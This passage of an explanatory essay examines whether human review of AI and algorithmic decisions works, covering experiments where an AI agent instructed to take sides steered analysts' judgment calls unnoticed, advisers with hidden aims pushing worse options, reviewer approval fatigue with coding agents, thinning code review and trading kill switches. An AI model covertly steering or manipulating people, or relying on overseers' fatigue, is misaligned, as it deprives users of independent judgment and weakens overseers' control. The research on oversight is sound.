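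The effect is the difference between two shares. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose the first option when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose that same option when the agent favours the other. The effect is *a* − *b*. If the two groups are equally large, the share who follow the agent is:

½[*a* + (1 − *b*)] = 50% + ½(*a* − *b*)

An effect of 72 points thus corresponds to a match rate of 50 + 36 = 86 percent. If nobody contradicted the agent just to oppose it, the coin flip determined 72 of every 100 decisions. The other 28 would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, and half of them matched the recommendation by chance.

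Override rates can make reviewers look more independent than they are. The coin flip that set the agent's recommendation determined nearly three-quarters of the analysts' decisions, yet the analysts departed from the agent in 14 percent of decisions, a rate many employers would take as a sign of healthy independence.

Randomising the recommendations also answers an objection that the US Chamber of Commerce raised in Colorado, that a reviewer who agrees with a score may have reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair when the software gives everyone its best estimate, even across a thousand hiring decisions. It doesn't apply when the advice is chosen at random, because reviewers' independent judgments would not vary systematically with that advice.

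The method has few safe uses at work. An employer could not ethically randomise whether software accuses a driver of fraud, but it could randomise the order in which reviewers see two equally qualified applicants, or use closed cases where nothing depends on the answer.

A large effect also does not prove that anyone did something wrong. It is sensible for an analyst with no strong view on weighting to accept an option after hearing a sound argument for it. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that their results hold whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. The problem arises when someone else treats the analyst's signature as a second opinion.

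### Reasons that came from the agent

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Leaving out the agent isn't necessarily dishonest. People don't usually cite the textbook where they learned an argument, and the question was about the reasons for a choice, not their source. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent's position was predetermined, and that analysts who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

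This is a problem for the kind of evidence regulators and courts look for. Under Colorado's rules, notes in which a manager explains a hiring decision would help the employer show that the manager examined the case independently. But the trial suggests that a reviewer can sincerely give specific, sensible reasons that all came from the system. An auditor would have found very little in the analysts' explanations to show which of them had thought for themselves.

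Anchoring and saved effort fit the conversations fairly well as explanations for the agent's influence, though the trial did not test the possible explanations separately. The agent stated its side first in 77 percent of decisions, probably before many analysts had formed a view. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39 percent of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Fear of having to justify an override seems a less likely explanation, since the analysts had no boss to punish them for disagreeing.

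### How far the trial's result extends

Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to take sides, and an agent without that instruction might argue less insistently. The trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations don't explain away the 72-point effect, but it could be much smaller for a recruiter with 15 years in the same industry.

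IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says that research experience did not reliably reduce the effect, and nor did self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. But with 50 participants, the trial could have detected only large differences between groups that varied in these traits.

KIberblick reports that even without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If ten analysts at ten firms use the agent and all decide to weight farms equally, a reader may take their agreement as strong evidence for that choice, when it could be closer to one opinion repeated ten times.

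Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. For these analysts, the assumption was mostly false, at least for decisions with several defensible answers.

The agent was also useful. According to IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But the comparison was not randomised. 新智元 reports that 11 of the 61 recruited analysts chose to work without AI, so the percentages correspond to about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who decline to use an agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or patience with the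 task.

The benefit, if real, is compatible with the loss of independence. An agent can prevent coding errors while also deciding matters of judgment, which, unlike coding, have no right answers. A firm that measures only errors would see its analysts improve and would have no sign that they had stopped making the choices it employs them to make.

Another experiment, published in PNAS in September 2026, tested the effect of advice favouring a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. One option was best by design. Participants then consulted an AI adviser, which in some groups had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers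 shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 percent of participants given one kind of misleading adviser and 78.9 percent of those given the other still called it helpful. The participants were consumers making personal choices, not reviewers with a duty to check, but their ratings are a warning to employers that judge a system by whether staff like it.

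### Biased recommendations in hiring

Hiring resembles the farming task when several applicants are equally qualified. Managers who pick any one of them make no error, but a system that always steers managers towards applicants from the same group still causes discrimination.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) tested how a recommendation changes a reviewer's decision in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 528 people online to screen candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Participants chose three people to interview from each set of five CVs. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student association, indicated race.

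The recommendations came from a simulated AI, so the researchers could set its bias, and they tested bias in favour of each group. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time when the bias was severe. Some participants followed biased recommendations even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant to them.

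The equal rates without AI suggest that participants acquired the preference from the system. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about a job's status 13 percent more often, so a reminder about bias had some effect but left most of the problem in place. Recruiters might take more care than online participants, who lose nothing by making a bad hire, but they might also have less time.

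*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

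The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. This evidence suggests that an employer would gain more by correcting the software than by adding a reviewer to catch its bias, but corrected software would probably not remove all bias from the final decision.

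The researchers also interviewed some of the participants afterwards and found that the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. This is closer to a failure of Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition, intentions that fit the role, than to a failure of attention. Recruiters do not need training in spotting bias if they already notice that a list favours men but follow it because they believe the company wants them to.

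### When a person and an AI do better together

Review may still be worthwhile if a person who follows most advice corrects enough mistakes to improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines this question in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone and the two performed together. From these results, the researchers calculated 370 effects.

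They expressed these as standardised differences, where 1 is a gap of one standard deviation:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Based on the first two rows, a vendor can truthfully advertise that people decide better with its AI than without it, and a critic can truthfully reply that the person or the AI, whichever is better, would have done better still alone. For an employer that already uses the software and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, the relevant comparison is between the AI with a reviewer and the AI alone.

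Two of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In one, people sorted images of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In the other, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot a fake review have no good basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

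When people worked with AI, performance fell on average in tasks that involved deciding between options, and improved in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. But relatively few of the measured effects came from creative tasks, and their average gain was not clearly different from zero.

These averages cover very different tasks, and most of the participants were not professionals overseeing a system they knew. The experiments also predate agents that do an hour of work on their own. Still, the pattern implies that adding a reviewer becomes more likely to reduce accuracy as AI improves and more workplaces move from the third row of the table to the fourth. The reviewer may remain valuable for other reasons, for instance because some errors are much worse than others, or because an applicant is entitled to have a person consider their case.

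AI recommendations do not always improve experts' decisions. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The doctors often overrode the tool when it was confident. Analysts in the Anthropic trial may have made the opposite mistake by following an agent that had no better grounds for a decision than they did.

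More recent work with agents suggests that people do use their own judgment in some conditions. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent to complete a data science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to accept finishing less of the test so that they could break the task into parts and examine what the agent had produced.

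This seems to conflict with the finding that experience did not protect analysts in the Anthropic trial. The likely reason for the difference is that experts know where to look for the flaw in an invalid solution, but a defensible choice of weighting has no flaw to find. However, one study had only 20 people and the other 50, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the contrast.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on a security operations centre where an AI companion investigated alerts and drafted tickets for the analysts. When analysts deleted the companion's recommendation, they still reused a median of 94.2 percent of its draft, compared with 97.2 percent when they kept the recommendation. Measuring influence by the share of text reused would therefore miss nearly all the disagreement. The companion also labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign.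 Their own judgment was most visible in these uncertain cases, which suggests that a system that flags uncertainty leaves more room for judgment. Whether they were right to close those alerts is unclear, because some of the verdicts had no clear ground truth.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

If reviewers so often follow bad advice and reject good advice, a law that relies on them may be worse than useless. The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 policy documents from around the world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

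1. Governments use algorithms for important decisions, and these algorithms can be inaccurate or unfair.
2. Policies respond by requiring a person to take part, whether by restricting fully automated decisions, by preserving the official's discretion or by demanding that the person's contribution be meaningful.
3. Such policies protect the public only if people can judge an algorithm's output, reject it when it is wrong and accept it when it is right.
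4. The evidence indicates that people cannot do this reliably.
5. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
6. They nevertheless reassure the public and lawmakers, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise face more resistance, and blame the official at the front line when something goes wrong.

The fourth premise draws on research into automation bias and the opposite failure, in which people override accurate outputs. Remedies such as training or explanations have helped inconsistently. Sterz and colleagues, like other critics, find it ironic that organisations often buy these systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then appoint the same experts to oversee them.

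The experiments published since 2022 mostly strengthen that premise, and the European professionals behaved as it predicts. The premise is about reliability in general, so people can still catch some errors.

The argument needs the sixth premise to show that the policy is harmful and not just ineffective, but this premise has less direct evidence behind it. Testing it requires knowing whether agencies would have rejected a faulty algorithm if they could not have promised human review. In some cases they might have bought it anyway and used it with no reviewer. The premise is plausible in employment, because many of the employers that the ICO examined wrongly believed their recruiters were making the decisions.

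Green writes about governments, but private employers that have to satisfy regulators have a similar motive for nominal review.

### Call workers who doubted the score

The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from a technical fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls.

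De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions when the score was right and when it was wrong. The tool had changed how the workers decided, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation.

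The result comes from real decisions by trained staff, unlike the results of most laboratory experiments. However, a "wrong" score here is one that differed from the score the tool should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor assessment of a family. Staff were also only less likely to follow wrong scores, which is far from catching every one.

The workers had independent evidence, which most of the people in the experiments lacked. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so a score of 3 for an alarming call would have seemed odd. The participants in Washington had only the CVs of equally qualified candidates, and no single CV could reveal that the AI favored a race. Anthropic's analysts had the same data as the agent. If this explanation is right, people can resist a faulty output when they have independent information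 about the case and know how to use it. The Allegheny result then shows where the fourth premise fails more than it refutes Green.

This would mean an employer can predict fairly well which of its reviews are likely to work. A manager who has watched someone work for a year may well spot a wrong productivity score, but a recruiter who sees only a ranking and the CVs it was based on probably won't notice if the ranking is biased.

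### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Under current policies, an agency can usually appoint a reviewer and assume the oversight works until someone is harmed.

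The proposal has weaknesses. The agency would produce the evidence about its own system, and a test with 50 volunteers may not predict what staff do in a busy office two years later. A strict standard could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, unless the agency's existing process had to meet the same standard. No legislature approves a private employer's hiring software. A regulator or a works council could do part of that job, but neither normally sees the software before the employer buys it.

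Another approach is to give people fewer outputs to judge, because they are poor at judging every one. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people and systems made more accurate decisions when the person could choose only from the set.

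For warehouse warnings, the software might narrow the cause of a 50-minute gap to a scanner fault or an unauthorised break and leave the manager to find out which. The manager then has no single answer to anchor on and spends time on the cases where the software is unsure. But the guarantee that a set includes the true cause holds only on average. At 95 percent, up to one set in 20 may leave it out, and if such a set contains only one cause, the warning goes out without anyone having checked it.

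## Approving the work of AI agents

Hundreds of an AI agent's actions may take effect before anyone looks at the result, whereas a manager who reads a drafted warning judges one output before it takes effect. Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to match 300 supplier invoices to the company's payments. The agent opens the files, corrects names, changes ledger entries and emails suppliers about missing documents. If at the twentieth invoice it mistakes two suppliers with similar names for the same company, many of its later actions will build on that error.

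People cannot read everything their agents produce when the agents work many more hours than they do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read their agents' output. Anthropic builds these agents and has reorganised its work around them, so most employers probably do not use agents this heavily yet.

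The clerk could oversee the agent in three ways, which many workplaces combine:

| | What the person sees | Cost in time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A request to run one command or change one file | Seconds per request, but the agent waits for every answer | The person approves out of habit, or cannot tell from one step where the task is heading |
| Watching and interrupting | A running record of what the agent does | As long as the agent works | Attention drifts, or the harm is done before the person reads about it |
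| Reviewing the result | A finished ledger, document or code change, often with the agent's summary | Minutes or hours per result | There is too much to read, and the result may not show what happened on the way |

### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

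Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They may well think harder about one large decision than about each of many small ones, although they often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

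Anthropic also tested detection with what amounts to a seeded error. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

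The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth request. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. People who could delete their own employer's database might take more care.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a human approver would have made little difference in this test. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

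In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But Willison points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the commands, and wants more independent verification of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

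Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands. An employer whose policy requires staff to approve every action could easily be wrong about whether they do.

One reason is that approval takes time. If the invoice agent asks for permission 300 times and the clerk takes ten seconds to answer each request, the clerk spends 50 minutes on approvals and can't do much other work in between. The agent also has to wait whenever the clerk is busy elsewhere. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report by Wilmers and colleagues, says that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person.

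Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that sits idle while it waits for approval may cost the company very little, and much less than a bad payment that a clerk approves to keep the agent moving.

### Watching and interrupting

Instead of approving each action, a person can let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users divide their effort between the two methods as they gain experience:

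| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In the first row, newer users are those with fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, those with around 10. The figure of over 40 percent is for users with about 750 sessions.

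Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of giving up oversight. That is plausible, but at least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. Users who have switched off approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

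The interruption rate, like the override rate, does not measure how well people detect errors. Many interruptions have little to do with harm. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted in 32 percent of cases to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, they had enough help to continue alone.

Watching an agent work is practical for short tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length of the longest turns, about one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An agent's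 record shows plenty of activity, but nearly all of it is routine, so the watcher still waits a long time for anything that matters.

The agent can help by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This would not help the clerk if the agent were confident that the two suppliers were one company.

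Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where step-by-step approval is less practical. Claude made these classifications, and it could not see any review that happened later in the customer's systems.

### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing only the result avoids constant approval requests, but someone still needs time to read it. Suppose a team of agents produces 200 code changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day. If an engineer can do five hours of this a day, the company would need ten reviewers.

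Suppose the company has only two reviewers, who have ten hours between them for review, and 10 of the 200 changes contain a serious error. Suppose also that a careful review catches 70 percent of these errors and a three-minute look catches 20 percent.

| What the reviewers do | Changes a person reads | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers read everything carefully | 200 | 7 |
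| Two reviewers spend three minutes on each change | 200 | 2 |
| Two reviewers read 40 random changes carefully | 40 | 1.4 |
| Two reviewers read the 40 riskiest changes, which contain 6 of the errors | 40 | 4.2 |

With two reviewers, reading only the 40 riskiest changes catches the most errors, but nobody reads the other 160. An employer that has to show a person's approval on every change would choose the three-minute look at each one and catch fewer than half as many errors. The advantage of reading the riskiest changes also depends on knowing which ones they are. If the 40 selected changes contain only two of the errors, the reviewers do no better than with a random sample.

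If the two reviewers read every change carefully, the backlog would grow by 160 changes a day. The company could instead limit the agents to 40 changes a day, which would waste much of what it paid for but allow the reviewers to check each one properly.

Some of an agent's actions can be sorted by whether they can be undone. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appear to make up only 0.8 percent of agent actions on its customer platform. At that rate, a task with 300 actions would contain two or three irreversible ones. The clerk could approve those individually and check the ledger at the end, provided the software recognises an irreversible action before it happens.

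People don't necessarily sort the work this way on their own. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades.

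Even a careful review of the result can miss decisions the agent made along the way. In the Anthropic trial, the agent steered analysts' choices before they wrote their recommendations. Similarly, a ledger can still balance after an agent has merged the records of the wrong two suppliers. The reviewer needs the agent's list of such decisions as well as the final figures, and somebody should occasionally check that list against the record of what the agent did.

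### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that ran into this capacity problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed code changes per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The developers' own use of AI explains a rise of roughly 1.5 times, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rest was due to AI. In total, the company produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Review changed considerably:

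| Share of changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic reviewer checked the change | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes by the end of the period, although the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes at the start, people commented on 39 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were about 310 changes in the same amount of time, of which people commented on roughly 65 and left 99 unreviewed, about nine times as many as at the start.

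*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 other organisations with AI projects. People there reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for other changes. The drop in both groups suggests that reviewers were generally short of time, not just more trusting of AI, though longer changes could also lower the rate.

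Such a decline can go unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can scrutinise, and notes that this can continue for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

### Is lighter review enough?

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found that the share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers at Anthropic deleted or reverted code written by agents about as often as code written by people.

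This is decent evidence that a software company can stop having a person read every change without a sudden collapse in quality. It may also mean that much of the earlier review had little effect on defects. Before AI wrote most of the code, reviewers were already approving about half of all changes without comment.

But the company moved much of the review work to automatic reviewers, so the result cannot show what would have happened if the company had reduced human review without replacing it. The developers also chose when to use AI and may have used it for safer changes.

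Reverts are also an incomplete measure of errors. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. A flaw that lets one customer open another's invoices might go undetected for a year. Programmers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes grew 2.6 times while all their changes grew 1.8 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They therefore do not rule out harm to quality.

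Harm can also increase if the share of faulty changes stays constant while the number of changes grows. If 2 percent of changes are faulty, 100 changes include two faulty ones and 310 include about six. In the study, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times even though reverts fell as a share of all changes.

The finding is least useful for work that is hard to reverse. Programmers can test a change automatically and often restore the old version in minutes, but an employer cannot take back rejection letters that an agent has sent to the wrong applicants. A company that wants to rely on lighter review could randomly assign similar changes to automatic review alone or to both automatic and careful human review. Specialists could then search both groups for faults months later.

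### Skill loss and the ironies of automation

A stable revert rate also does not show whether the company's engineers will still understand the code well enough to review it in five years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. Repeated requests tire them, and the volume of output makes them passive. Because the agent does the work, they get less practice at it and become worse at judging it. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without much thought.

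The argument comes from Bainbridge's 1983 paper. Designers automate a plant but leave the operators to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators may have lost their skill through lack of use, and an unusual fault demands more skill than normal. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

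Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log makes people attentive, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval records have the same weakness. She argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the person monitoring those decisions has "an impossible task". This applies more strongly to watching an agent work than to reviewing a code change, which can wait until the reviewer has had time to think.

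Some steps in Mitchell and colleagues' argument are better supported than others. The best supported is fatigue within a session, for which Anthropic's testers provide fairly direct evidence. For lasting skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and on developers' own accounts. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but reduced connectivity during a task need not mean a lasting loss of skill. Their claim that training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee is an argument rather than a finding, and they call this feedback loop "potential".

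They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people could not learn to do it. Anthropic's usage data shows that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, but not whether they catch more errors as a result.

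Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. These remedies take time. One afternoon a week of writing code without AI is about a tenth of an engineer's working hours, which a company trying to double its output may be reluctant to give up.

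The problem could worsen when today's reviewers retire. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Many engineers who now review agents' code learned by writing and repairing code themselves. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27 to 9 percent. If other companies do the same, fewer people will get the experience that reviewers need, and employers may have to provide it deliberately, even when their agents seldom fail.

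## Limits, monitoring and stop controls in algorithmic trading

Unlike an AI agent's code change, an order to buy shares at the current price can't wait until tomorrow for approval. Trading algorithms can react to a new price in microseconds (millionths of a second). If an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and a trader needs five seconds to approve each one, approving one second of trading would take about 83 minutes.

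Trading firms leave individual orders to software, while people set limits beforehand, watch the algorithm as it trades and stop it if something goes wrong. A pre-trade control is an automatic limit that can block an order before it reaches the market. A kill switch cancels a trading system's open orders and stops new ones.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

Most of the European requirements come from a technical standard, RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The current British text is in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK changed the article on annual self-assessments in October 2025, but the articles on kill switches (12), pre-trade controls (15), real-time monitoring (16) and post-trade controls (17) still date from January 2021. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, an FCA review of firms' controls in August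 2025 introduced no new rules.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, examined firms' pre-trade controls after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. It found that most firms had them, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA then issued non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

The guidance also addresses token human involvement, a problem that arises in employment law too. EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a person authorises the order before it goes out. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a trader approve its orders. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

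The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. The controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Brokers must also apply controls to the orders of customers who trade through their connection. The chief executive certifies the controls every year, and *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certificate.

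In June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rules 611 and 610(e), according to Markets Media's *SIFMA Statement on SEC's Proposed Amendments to Reg NMS* (2026). Those rules concern the prices at which orders trade and the quotes that exchanges display, and are separate from the market access rule.

Neither RTS 6 nor the US rule sets the size of a firm's limits. Two firms can follow the same rule while one stops its algorithm after $1 million of orders and the other after $100 million.

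### Testing and sign-off

Suppose an algorithm is about to buy 100 shares at $50 each, an order worth $5,000. Under RTS 6, people and software divide the work of controlling that order roughly as follows:

| Step | What people decide | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and sign-off | Whether the algorithm may trade, and within what limits | Runs the algorithm in a test environment |
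| Pre-trade limits | How tight each limit is, and whether to allow an exception | Blocks orders outside the limits |
| Real-time monitoring | Whether an alert means that something is wrong | Raises the alert |
| Kill switch | Whether to stop | Cancels the open orders |
| Post-trade checks | What to do about a mismatch or a risky position | Compares records and calculates exposure |

A person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before a firm starts using it and again before any substantial update. The firm has to test the algorithm separately from its live systems and show that it does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm also sets limits on the number and value of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many instruments and trading venues it may use. It records who made and who approved each material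 change to the software.

Authorisation before launch is the only step at which people can take as long as they need to review a trading algorithm, but it can still be a formality. The person who authorises the algorithm may see only the developers' summary of the tests, and everyone may expect the launch to happen on schedule.

The tests can also be too easy. Every year, firms must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A firm that has had six quiet months could pass this test and then fail in a crisis that brings five times its usual volume. ESMA adds that many small adjustments can together amount to a material change that goes untested because no single adjustment seemed big enough to require a test.

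### Pre-trade limits

Once the algorithm is live, software compares the $5,000 order with several limits before it leaves the firm. Article 15 requires all of those below, and each misses some kinds of mistakes:

| Control | What it stops | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced outside a set range | Buying the wrong share at a normal price |
| Maximum order value or volume | A single order that is unusually large | Thousands of small orders |
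| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | A slow error that lasts all day |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times | A harmful first trade |

Limits on single orders are easy to get around by accident. Suppose a fund wants to buy $2 million of shares, and an algorithm splits the purchase into 400 orders of $5,000. If the maximum order value is $1 million, each order passes even though the whole purchase is twice the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limit to the original order as well as to each part. Firms should also keep a running total, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying after the 400th order.

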